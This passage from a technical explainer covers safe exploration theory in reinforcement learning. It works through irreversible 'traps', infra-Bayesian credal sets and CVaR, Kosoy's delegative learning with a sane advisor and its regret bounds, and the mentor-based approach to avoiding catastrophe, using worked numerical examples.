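- Its worst-case return is therefore T times the smaller of p and 1−p.
- This is largest at p = 1/2, so the maximin value is T/2, or 1/2 per step.
- A learner that tosses a fair coin attains this value and has zero regret.

The coin-tossing learner behaves exactly as before and still ends up in Hell half the time. Its regret falls from T/2 to zero because the benchmark has fallen from T, the return of a policy that knows the right action, to T/2, the best return any policy can guarantee without knowing it.

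Even the value of T/2 depends on nature, as Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent, deciding which action is right before the coin lands. If each action instead has its own credal set and both sets include Hell, nature can make both actions lead to Hell. The maximin value is then 0, and every policy has zero regret.

Kosoy noted in 2018 that the trap formally disappears if we replace the two environments with a single one in which a fair coin decides which action is right, because no policy can do better than T/2 in that environment. Whether an action counts as a trap therefore depends on which uncertainty the designer assigns to the learner and which to the world. The table shows the worst-case regret for a run of 1,000 steps.

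| Description of the problem | Benchmark | Regret of always taking action 1 | Regret of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses, A and B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| One environment, in which a fair coin decides which action is right | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| One credal set, with the right action settled in advance | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| A separate credal set for each action, both including Hell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

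Adding the vague hypothesis to a class does not help if the precise ones stay in. Even a class with just A and the credal set from the third row is unlearnable. For p of at least 1/2, regret is (1−p)T against A and (p−1/2)T against the credal set. These add up to T/2, so the larger is at least T/4. For smaller p, regret against A alone is more than T/2. To get a no-regret guarantee, the designer has to remove A as a separate hypothesis, which also removes any guarantee that the learner will do well if A is true.

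### When worst-case evaluation does avoid a trap

Heaven or Hell has no safe action. Suppose instead that action a gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever, while action b leads irreversibly to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. If one credal set contains both possibilities for b, then the worst-case value is 0 for b and 0.6 for a. The learner therefore takes a, never enters the trap and has zero regret.

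If the two possibilities are separate hypotheses, the class is again unlearnable. A learner that takes b with probability q loses 0.4(1−q) per step if b is good and 0.6q if b is bad. The larger of these losses is smallest at q = 0.4, where it is 0.24. A learner that uses the credal set avoids the trap by giving up the opportunity. If b would have paid 1, this learner misses 0.4 on every step and never has a reason to find out, much like the learner that stays with arm 2.

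But zero regret does not guarantee that a learner will stay out of a trap, even one it knows about. Suppose the only hypothesis is that action a gives a reward between 0.5 and 1 on each step and action b leads to a permanent reward of 0. Over 1,000 steps, the maximin value is 500. Consider a learner that takes action a until it has collected 500 and then takes action b. If the reward for action a is always 0.5, the learner reaches 500 only at the end of the run. If the reward is always 1, the learner reaches 500 halfway through, enters the trap and collects nothing more. It has no regret in either case because it never collects less than 500.

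No sensible algorithm would do this on purpose. Kosoy has made that point about a milder version of the problem, in which a learner knows that a hot stove burns its hand but is no longer guaranteed to avoid the stove once the rest of the world turns out better than the worst case. A natural algorithm touches the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes that beneficial. However, she also suspects that a learner with a sufficiently rich prior must sometimes touch the stove and get burned, because there is always some way in which touching it might help.

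A richer class would rule out the jump after 500 steps. If the class included the hypothesis that *a* always gives a reward of 1, the jump would leave the learner with a regret of 500 against that hypothesis. The maximin guarantee therefore protects the learner from a known trap only to the extent that the learner's hypotheses reflect how good the safe alternative is.

### CVaR as a credal set

The adversary in the earlier comparison of static and iterated CVaR also chooses from a set of distributions. If P is the model's distribution of the return X, static CVaR at level τ equals the minimum of E_Q[X] over all distributions Q whose density relative to P is at most 1/τ. In the first CVaR example, the return was 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. At τ = 0.1, the adversary can multiply each probability by up to ten. It raises the probability of 0 to 0.5 and assigns the remaining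 0.5 to 50. The resulting mean is 25, which matches the direct calculation.

These distributions form a credal set, so a CVaR learner with a fixed model chooses the same policy as an infra-Bayesian learner with that set as its only hypothesis. If ruin means a return of 0 and every other outcome gives the same positive return, the learner treats a trap with modelled probability p as having probability min(1, p/τ). A trap with p = 0 therefore keeps probability 0 for every τ. Entropic risk also ignores such a trap, because an outcome with probability 0 adds nothing to E[exp(−βX)].

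Other credal sets can allow an event that the model rules out. One standard choice gives a weight of 0.99 to the model and 0.01 to any distribution. The table compares the two.

| Trap probability in the model | Worst case under CVaR, τ = 0.05 | Worst case with 1% left open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.060 |

CVaR gives more weight to risks already in the model, whereas leaving 1% of the probability open adds a risk that may be missing from it. But if the designer leaves the same 1% open for every action, each action's value becomes 0.99 times its expected return plus 0.01 times the worst possible return. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so the learner's choices don't change. To steer the learner away from a possible trap, the credal set has to be wider for the dangerous action than for the safe one, so the designer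 needs some knowledge of which actions might be dangerous.

The theorems also make different assumptions about where the data come from. Regret bounds for CVaR assume that the observations follow P and that the adversary is only a way of scoring them. Appel and Kosoy let nature choose any distribution in the set on every round, in response to everything the learner has done. They contrast this with most learning theory for robust MDPs, which has a credal set for each transition but trains the learner on data from the centre of each set, as in a simulator.

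### The regret bound for robust decisions

The main theorem of Appel and Kosoy applies to a learner that keeps a running estimate of how the environment responds to each action. The theorem depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, their measure of how hard a hypothesis class is to learn. A learner can tolerate a poor action if the result lets it rule out false hypotheses. The coefficient measures the loss that remains under hypotheses too similar to the current estimate for the learner to distinguish from it.

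The parameter ε sets how close a hypothesis can be to the estimate before it counts as too close. A hypothesis is close if the estimate lies nearly inside its credal sets, because nature could then produce the estimated behaviour while remaining consistent with the hypothesis. The cutoff is gradual, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

For T rounds and a failure probability δ, the theorem states that the regret of their algorithm against every hypothesis in the class is at most

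2T × (coefficient at ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β caps the total squared error of the estimates, and α caps the total amount by which they overstate the reward. This β is unrelated to risk aversion. Classical theory needs no separate α, because accurate estimates can't stay too high for long. With credal sets, an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high on every round. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the reward is always 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but overstates the reward by 0.1 each time.

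Appel and Kosoy control both quantities with an estimator that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that, if true, profits when the market's predictions conflict with it. An extra bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overstates the reward. The estimator sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep profiting and both kinds of error must stay small. For 100 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000, β is about 14.5 and α about 596. If the coefficient happens to equal ε, regret is at most about 1,360 out of a possible 10,000.

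They also prove a lower bound. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret to a power of T with an exponent below 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow slowly enough, their algorithm can.

### Whether the rounds amount to resets

M(a) is the same on every round regardless of what happened before, so the learner can always get the full maximin value from the next round on. In this respect a round works like an episode that ends in a reset, although nothing in this framework returns the learner to a starting state between rounds, and nature's choices may depend on the full history.

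An environment with a trap can still be consistent with such a hypothesis, but the guarantee then becomes trivial. In Kosoy's two-state world, action a gives a reward of 1 until the learner takes b, after which both actions give 0 forever. Any true hypothesis must allow a reward of 0 for both actions, because each gives 0 after some histories. The maximin value is therefore 0, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner's reward will be at least 0.

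When Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to robust MDPs, the resets are explicit. Each round is an episode that begins from the same starting state. The learner's action is its policy for the episode, and its observation is the resulting trajectory. If the total reward in an episode is bounded by about 1, regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3).

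The improvement takes many episodes to appear. Suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 500,000 episodes for the new bound to fall below the regret of a learner that earns nothing. It takes about 50 million (S⁷A, for S states and A actions) for it to fall below the earlier bound, after adjusting for the different reward scales. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

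Kosoy proved an infra-Bayesian learnability theorem for a single run, for hypotheses with finitely many states, including hidden ones. The theorem requires every hypothesis to be communicating in a stronger sense than before. For any two states, the learner must have a policy that gets from one to the other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the limits of the hypothesis.

Suppose that under some hypothesis, a broken machine recovers with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5 on each step. Nature can make recovery take as long as 100 steps on average but can't prevent it, so the breakdown doesn't violate the condition. If the range is instead 0 to 0.5, nature can choose 0 on every step, and the hypothesis is no longer communicating. The theorem therefore excludes hypotheses that leave open whether a mistake is permanent, as well as those under which it definitely is.

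### Experiments with a "trap bandit"

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it in an environment they call a trap bandit. One of its two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, it has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000 on each pull.

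The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but it puts the "safe" and "risky" worlds in one credal set without assigning a probability to either. The two Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. The greedy agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, while the Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true. The next table shows regret against a policy that knows the true world.

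| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
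| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Aryal and colleagues do not state the run length or the chance of a catastrophe per pull, but the regrets are consistent with a run of 100 steps and a chance of 0.01. The dangerous arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world, 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the dangerous arm, and 960 to pulling it on every step.

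The infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior is right and does far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. In exchange, it does poorly in safe worlds, where its regret of 39.6 means that it pulls the worse arm on 99 steps out of 100. On the same assumed numbers, always avoiding the higher-reward arm improves the average result only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

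Despite its name, the environment contains no traps in the sense used so far. It has no states, so after a reward of −1,000 the agent faces the same two arms with the same probabilities. A mistake loses a lot of reward, but the agent can learn from it and do better on the next step. The experiment therefore tests robustness to a wrong prior about danger. Multi-step problems remain future work, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly.

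### Should a theory exclude unlearnable worlds?

Credal sets leave the problem of traps open, so we still have to decide which environments a theory of learning should cover. Kosoy debated this question with a critic of her research agenda in 2018. She argued that no algorithm can do well in every environment, so a theory that explains why intelligence works must assume something about the world.

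She suggested that people avoid fatal mistakes partly because they live in a fairly forgiving environment. A single person or small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, so history resembles episodic learning with each human life as an episode. The critic objected that people also avoid traps by thinking. Nobody could have learned by trial and error in one lifetime that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy the ozone layer, and nuclear deterrence has to work without test wars. Most species have gone extinct, and the critic would not accept an outcome in which 99% of people died even if the survivors could rebuild.

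Kosoy replied that she used "learning" to mean any method that copes with an initially unknown environment, including reasoning from what is already known. She proposed a layered condition on the world. A simple learner can explore for a while with little risk of meeting a trap. Its observations then allow a more powerful learner to explore further, again with little risk, and so on. In such a world, a learner can find out about each trap before reaching it.

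The critic found this line of research interesting but expected the real world not to meet the condition, and so would not consider it safe to run an algorithm that relied on that condition. For example, if an agent that uses posterior sampling, like the Thompson agent above, assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it draws a hypothesis. If that probability stayed at 5%, the chance of at least one war in 20 draws would be 64%.

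Kosoy expected the agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because its initial, peaceful policy would lose value quickly if that hypothesis were true. She sketched a formula in which a hypothesis's probability falls exponentially with the regret of the agent's own policy under that hypothesis. The critic called this a hack that assumes the environment is kind in general, and wanted an account of the specific ways in which it is kind, such as that physical effects are mostly local and tend to die out. Kosoy thought such principles reasonable and interpreted several of them to mean that the world is effectively reversible for anyone who does not disturb it too much.

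A weakness of the formula is that, in Heaven or Hell, it can make an agent almost certain of its environment before the agent has observed anything. An agent that leans towards environment A takes action 1, which has no regret in A and the maximum regret in B. The formula then moves probability from B to A. With regret on a scale from 0 to 1 and a strength parameter of 10, odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of either environment satisfy the formula.

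Kosoy presented the same example to the critic as a panel with two buttons and asked which assumption should exclude it. The critic answered that theorists should exclude neither environment and should give up asymptotic optimality. Instead, the critic said, the agent should maximize expected value under a well-chosen prior.

Kosoy had two main objections to that. First, finding the policy with the best expected value seems computationally feasible only for certain learnable classes, though she had no proof. Second, a standard that holds only on average over a prior does not explain why intelligent agents succeed in this particular world. An agent whose prior gives a real chance that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. Kosoy calls this failure "Bayesian paranoia". The critic answered that evolution had tried many priors and kept one that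 works, but granted that the existence of a simple prior that works here still needs an explanation.

Neither option provides a guarantee for the two buttons. The critic's agent has an expected regret of T/2 at even odds, and Kosoy's theory does not cover the case. She also acknowledged that her layered condition may be circular, since it may require nothing beyond a learnable prior. For any learnable class, the learner's own algorithm is already a policy that mostly avoids traps.

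Kosoy's 2023 account of the same research agenda still lists traps as an open problem. She places infra-Bayesian learning under a separate problem, in which the true environment is missing from the hypotheses. She writes that finding the policy with the best expected value becomes intractable even for a few deterministic MDPs with few states, and that theorists lack a good definition of learnability, or of a rate of learning, for classes with traps. She considers the problem especially acute when other agents are present, because everything the learner does to them is irreversible if nobody can erase their memories. She proposes studying "metacognitive" agents as one direction. Her own earlier result on traps relies on an advisor.

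She also explains why excluding traps by assumption would not be enough. For example, a terminal might give a reward of 1 per step once the learner has entered the right password of 20 binary digits, and let it start again after each wrong attempt. No mistake is permanent, but a learner that doesn't know the password has about a million possibilities to try, which takes roughly 10 million steps on average, while a learner that knew it would need only 20.

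## What can an advisor who avoids traps guarantee?

An advisor who knows the 20-digit password can type it once while the learner watches, and the learner then knows it. This kind of help also works where trial and error would be fatal. In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for a learner that gets such help and has only one run, in an environment that may contain traps. She calls this setting *delegative reinforcement learning*.

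On each step, the learner either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment exactly as if the learner had taken it. The learner sees this action and the next state, but the advisor does not explain its choice or warn about the actions it did not choose.

### A sane advisor

Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

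- It takes only actions that preserve the highest long-run value available from that state.
- It takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε, where "optimal" means best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1.

An advisor can be sane without performing the task well. Kosoy used the example of a machine with three buttons when discussing an earlier version of the theory. One button does useful work for a reward of 1, one does nothing for a reward of 0, and one puts the machine in a trap where every later reward is 0. An advisor who idles 85% of the time, works 15% of the time and never presses the trap button is 0.1-sane. This advisor earns an average of only 0.15 per step, and so would a learner that always delegated to it.

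The words "in every state" are more demanding. They include states that the advisor would never have reached alone and may not understand.

### The algorithm

The learner starts with a uniform prior over N hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule for the environment with an advisor policy that is ε-sane for that environment. The learner already knows the reward of each state.

Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check and a rule for dropping unlikely hypotheses:

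1. At the start of each interval of L steps, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, the learner goes through all the surviving hypotheses. If the advisor might take that action under every one of them, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. The learner updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
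4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on any actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

The check in step 2 relies on the advisor's sanity. If a sane advisor might take an action under some hypothesis, the action can't lead to a trap under that hypothesis. An action that passes the check for every surviving hypothesis is therefore safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them. Step 4 lets the learner take calculated risks, since it may then take an action that is fatal only under a discarded hypothesis.

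In Heaven or Hell, a sane advisor must take the good action, because the other leads to a trap. The learner has two hypotheses, environment A with an advisor who takes action 1 and environment B with an advisor who takes action 2. Suppose B is true.

- The learner draws A, whose best policy takes action 1.
- Under B the advisor would never take action 1, so the learner delegates.
- The advisor takes action 2. This is impossible under A, so the probability of B rises to 1.
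- The learner is now in Heaven, knows which environment it is in, and never delegates again.

If the learner had drawn B first, action 2 would have failed the check under A, and the outcome would have been the same. Delegating once reduces the worst-case regret from at least T/2 to zero.

The machine with three buttons takes a little longer. A learner that doesn't know which button is which has six hypotheses. It delegates until the advisor presses the useful button, which takes about seven delegations on average (1/0.15). It then recognises that button by its reward and presses it forever. Its long-run average reward is 1 per step, compared with the advisor's 0.15.

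### The regret bound

Kosoy's Theorem 1 limits the regret averaged over the N hypotheses, on a scale from 0 to 1. With A now standing for the number of actions, the bound is

C × [ηN + t/L + √((1−γ)L ln N/η) + (1−γ)L ln N (1/ε + A)/η²].

C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. t measures how steeply the value of a state can change as γ approaches 1, averaged over the hypotheses. It reflects the reward lost to a recoverable mistake. Suppose a mistake interrupts a steady reward of 1 per step for 50 steps. The value right after the mistake is γ⁵⁰, which has a slope of 50 at γ = 1, so t is 50.

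Kosoy relates t to the bias span. In her two-state world with a permanent trap, the bias span is 0, and t is also 0 because neither state's value depends on γ. Neither quantity reflects the trap, but this is not a problem here because the first term already accounts for traps.

The next table shows the size of each term for 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of 3.8 × 10¹² steps. For these values, Kosoy's recommended settings are η = 0.001 and L = 1,100.

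| Term | Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | Discarding the true hypothesis, after which the learner may enter a trap | 0.010 |
| t/L | Changing plans at the end of each interval | 0.009 |
| √((1−γ)L ln N/η) | Following policies designed for a wrong hypothesis | 0.001 |
| (1−γ)L ln N (1/ε + A)/η² | Delegating to an advisor who may act suboptimally | 0.010 |

The first term comes from the risk that the learner discards the true hypothesis. Each time the learner discards hypotheses, the chance that the true one has fallen below the threshold is at most η. This can happen at most N − 1 times, so the overall chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% in the example. As long as the true hypothesis remains, every action by the learner or the advisor preserves the highest long-run value.

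The last term depends on how often the learner delegates. The learner delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation provides information. Kosoy proves that the expected information per delegation is at least of order ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). In the example, her explicit version of this bound allows about 61,000 delegations on average, or one for every 60 million steps of the horizon.

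A lower η makes it less likely that the learner will discard the truth, but it requires more delegations. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of plan but more time spent on each wrong hypothesis. Kosoy's Corollary 1 balances these losses by letting η shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4). The regret under every hypothesis is then at most

C × [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1)(1−γ)]^(1/4).

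The corollary requires γ to be high enough, partly so that the best policies no longer change with the horizon. Total regret, before it is scaled to between 0 and 1, grows like the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations grows like the fourth root of the horizon.

A learner that loses everything has a regret of 1. With the numbers above and C set to 1, this bound falls below that only for horizons beyond about 3.8 × 10⁸ steps. Bringing it down to 0.1 requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. If C were 10, both horizons would be 10,000 times longer.

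Much of this wait comes from requiring the guarantee to hold under every hypothesis. Kosoy gets from the average to the worst case by multiplying the bound by N. Because the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the horizon, offsetting a factor of 10 takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. The bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses becomes informative after about 38,000 steps. The seven delegations for the three-button machine suggest that easy problems may also need far less help than the theorem allows.

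### What the learner must know in advance

The theorem covers a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues write that its bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound does not include that number. Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states for later work. The bound's dependence on N, the number of hypotheses, can be worse than linear growth in the number of states. With 10 states, 5 actions and only two possible transition rules for each of the 50 state-action pairs, there are 2⁵⁰ hypotheses, or about 10¹⁵. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound then becomes informative after about 10⁹⁴ steps.

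Plaut and colleagues also object that the learner must compute a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. A short list of hypotheses makes the computation easy, but the list must include the true environment paired with the advisor's true policy. A learner with a correct model of the environment but a wrong model of the advisor has no guarantee. It could, for example, believe that the advisor might press a button that the real advisor knows to be fatal.

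The designer must also choose η and L for a particular discount factor. A learner set up for a horizon of a million steps doesn't become safer if it runs for a billion, because its threshold for discarding hypotheses doesn't change.

### From a near-rational advisor to a sane one

Kosoy developed the sane advisor in stages. In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner can't see the rewards and has to infer what is worth doing from the advisor's choices. Its result covers general environments, not just MDPs, and allows a countably infinite set of hypotheses.

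In exchange, the advisor has to be close to rational. It can be a *soft maximiser*, which gives every action some probability but makes better actions exponentially more likely. The sharpness of this preference must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t now stands for the horizon.

For the three-button machine with a horizon of a million steps, a sharpness of 10,000 is right at the edge of this condition. Pressing the fatal button loses nearly all the available value, so the advisor does it with probability about e^(−10,000). Idling for one step loses only a millionth of the value, so the advisor works just 1% more often than it idles. The learner delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, then always presses the button the advisor pressed most often.

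The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two kinds of loss. The learner acts alone when some action has an expected loss below a threshold, and otherwise delegates. Raising the threshold increases the loss from the learner's own mistakes and reduces the loss from the advisor's. The two losses are equal when the learner delegates about t^(2/3) times, and the advisor must be sharp enough to make their sum negligible.

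A reader of the post objected that a soft maximiser enters traps with positive probability, so a learner that relies on one must have linear regret. Kosoy replied that this would be true if the policies were fixed. In her setting, both the advisor and the learner adapt to the horizon t, and the probability p(t) of entering a trap tends to zero as t grows. The expected loss is then about p(t) × t, which grows more slowly than t. The reader accepted this, and paraphrased it as the advisor becoming more careful as more is at stake.

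The reply is mathematically correct but doubtful as a description of people, because nobody avoids a mistake with probability 1 − e^(−10,000). It also doesn't help the 2019 algorithm, which treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it. With a soft maximiser as the advisor, every action passes this check, so the learner would never delegate and would end up in Hell half the time. The later algorithm needs an advisor whose probability of a fatal action is exactly zero.

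Kosoy introduced that advisor in October 2017, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The environments are finite MDPs. Because the learner can now see its rewards, it no longer has to infer the goal from the advisor's habits, and the advisor can be as lazy as the one who idles 85% of the time.

Both posts also allow for *corrupt states*, where the advisor is no longer reliable, for example because someone has manipulated the person or tampered with the channel. In the first post, the advisor must avoid corruption as strongly as if the worst possible policy would take over afterwards. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, since a learner may know enough by then to continue without the advisor. The 2019 paper left out corruption for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),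 which funded the work.

### Does such an advisor exist?

Kosoy writes in the October post that her requirement is still unrealistic for humans. It also assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe alone, which makes the theory unsuitable for the use that interests her most, an AI that prevents catastrophes. MIRI mentions a later variant in which the learner can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not.

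A critic made the same point in a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, arguing that an advisor would have to understand much of what the AI is doing, including its model of the world, to know which actions are catastrophic. Kosoy agreed that there was a problem. A person may act sensibly alone but be unable to take over from the AI halfway through a plan, because the reasoning behind the plan is hidden inside the AI. This could happen even if the AI behaved exactly as the person would have.

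Her proposed solution is for the advisor to keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action, with the diary counted as part of the environment. A learner that takes only actions the advisor might take in the same situation then has to keep the diary too.

The critic still objected that if an AI were building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors could not judge the next step. The critic added that requiring the AI to explain the plan in the diary first would just be transparency under another name. Kosoy answered that the explanation would follow from the theory without a separate technique. The advisor would not build a reactor without having read an explanation of reactors, so the learner would not either.

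The argument fits the algorithm, whose safety check is based on what the advisor would do in the current state. But it was only a sketch, and Kosoy said she would like to see a formal analysis. It also requires the learner's hypotheses to describe accurately which explanations would convince the advisor. A persuasive but false explanation would be a corrupt state, which the 2019 theorem doesn't cover.

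### Demonstrations of the learner's own plans

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) replaces the advisor's judgement with *rollouts*, which are sample runs of a policy the learner specifies. In Heaven or Hell, the learner can request one rollout of action 1 and see whether the rewards are 1 or 0, so nobody needs to know the right action in advance.

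However, somebody must be able to carry out a possibly fatal policy without harming the learner, which is much like having a simulator or a spare copy of the machine. Kosoy wrote her paper for cases where a simulation can't reproduce every detail of the physical world, such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft. An advisor is more useful in those cases, provided that somebody already knows how to avoid traps.

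Maillard and colleagues prove that what they call active regret is of order √T after T steps in a large class of multichain MDPs, with rollouts that contain about log T transitions in total. Kosoy's rates are T^(3/4) for regret and T^(1/4) for delegations, if we take T as the effective horizon. At a million steps, ignoring constants, Maillard and colleagues' rates give a regret of 1,000 with 14 rollout transitions, while Kosoy's give a regret of 31,600 with 32 delegations. This comparison is rough because the two results use different kinds of help and measure regret differently. Maillard and colleagues also tested their algorithm on small grid worlds and report that it did better than UCRL and R-Max, another standard optimistic algorithm.

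According to Plaut and colleagues, this bound grows linearly with the number of states and contains a parameter γ\* that depends on the environment. A designer who doesn't know γ\* therefore can't use the √T rate to work out how much regret to expect. Kosoy's t depends on the environments too, but the designer can calculate it from the list of hypotheses before the run starts. In both papers the number of states is finite, so in a long enough run the learner could ask about every state.

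### What carries over to risk-averse learners

Both guarantees concern expected return. A learner that uses CVaR needs two further things, the first of which is a different definition of safety. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while action b gives 1 per step forever with probability 0.51 and 0 per step forever otherwise. The long-run value of b is 0.51, so by Kosoy's definition b is the only safe action and a sane advisor must take it. At τ = 0.05, however, the CVaR of b is 0 and that of a is 0.5. A risk-neutral advisor would therefore count as sane even though it leads a CVaR learner to a permanent reward of 0 with probability 0.49.

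The guarantee does carry over if the best expected return doesn't depend on such gambles. Let V be the best expected return and X the learner's return, both between 0 and 1. The formula for CVaR as a maximum over c gives, with c = V, a CVaR of at least V − E[max(V − X, 0)]/τ. No policy has a CVaR above V, so

CVaR regret ≤ (ordinary regret + E[max(X − V, 0)])/τ.

The extra expectation is the average amount by which lucky runs exceed V. It is zero in a deterministic environment and tends to zero wherever luck averages out over a long run. For action b it is about 0.25, which rightly makes the bound useless at τ = 0.05.

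A CVaR learner also needs a much longer horizon to get the same guarantee as a risk-neutral learner. At τ = 0.05, its regret bound is 20 times as large. Because Kosoy's bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the horizon, offsetting that factor takes a horizon 160,000 times as long. In a deterministic environment with the earlier numbers and C = 1, the CVaR bound becomes informative after about 6 × 10¹³ steps.

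For the other risk measures, the guarantee depends on the trap probability δ. Averaged over the hypotheses, δ is at most η(N − 1), so under any single hypothesis it is at most ηN(N − 1). With Kosoy's choice of η, this bound falls as the inverse fourth root of the horizon. The table combines this bound with the earlier thresholds for a learner that earns the maximum unless it enters a trap on its first step. It again uses 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10, and treats the effective horizon as the length of the run.

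| Risk measure | Trap probability that costs 10% of the return | Horizon at which the limit on δ reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Entropic, β = 1/T | 0.06 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 0.005 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| EVaR, α = 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10⁶⁶ |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | About e^(−0.09T) | Never |

The last row would stay the same for any polynomial rate. If δ shrinks like T^(−k), the entropic score of the run is about (k/β) log T. With β = 0.1 and a run of 10¹² steps, that is 69 for k = 1/4 and only about 28,000 for k = 100, out of a possible 10¹². The soft maximiser of the first post may not be careful enough either, because its condition permits a trap probability of e^(−T^0.7). That gives a score of T^0.7/β, which is about 0.25% of the maximum for the same β and T.

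Choosing an exponentially small η doesn't solve this. The limit on the number of delegations is proportional to 1/η, so it would soon exceed the length of the run, and the theorem would allow the learner to delegate on every step. Delegating every step to a sane advisor reduces the probability of an avoidable trap to zero, but the learner then performs no better than the advisor, which means 0.15 per step on the three-button machine.

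Entropic risk is compatible with learning when the observations rule out false hypotheses completely. In Heaven or Hell, the advisor's first action reduces the probability of the wrong environment to exactly zero, and the learner never risks discarding the true one. The learner has no chance of entering Hell, so its regret is zero for every β. In a noisy environment, the same evidence would leave the wrong hypothesis with a small positive probability, and the learner would have to decide when that probability was small enough to ignore.

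## What can a mentor guarantee when no state ever repeats?

With finitely many states, a learner can eventually ask the mentor about each one. But a self-driving car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so a learner that asks about every new state would never stop asking. To ask less often, it must judge which earlier states resemble the current one and reuse the mentor's answers from those.

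Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each state as a point in n-dimensional space and assume that the mentor's choices carry over between nearby points. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the learner takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Their assumption, *local generalization*, is that some number L satisfies

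|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance from s to s′)

for all states s and s′. Both terms concern safety in s. The first is for the action the mentor takes there, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in s′. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.01, borrowing the action from s′ adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

Suppose a mentor drives over a bridge if the truck weighs less than 10 tonnes and otherwise takes a safe detour. If the chance of collapse rises steadily from 0 at 10 tonnes to 1 at 12 tonnes, L = 0.5 per tonne is enough. If the bridge always collapses above 10 tonnes and never below, no finite L works, because crossing is safe just below 10 tonnes and fatal just above. Local generalization therefore requires the alternatives to be almost equally safe wherever the mentor switches actions.

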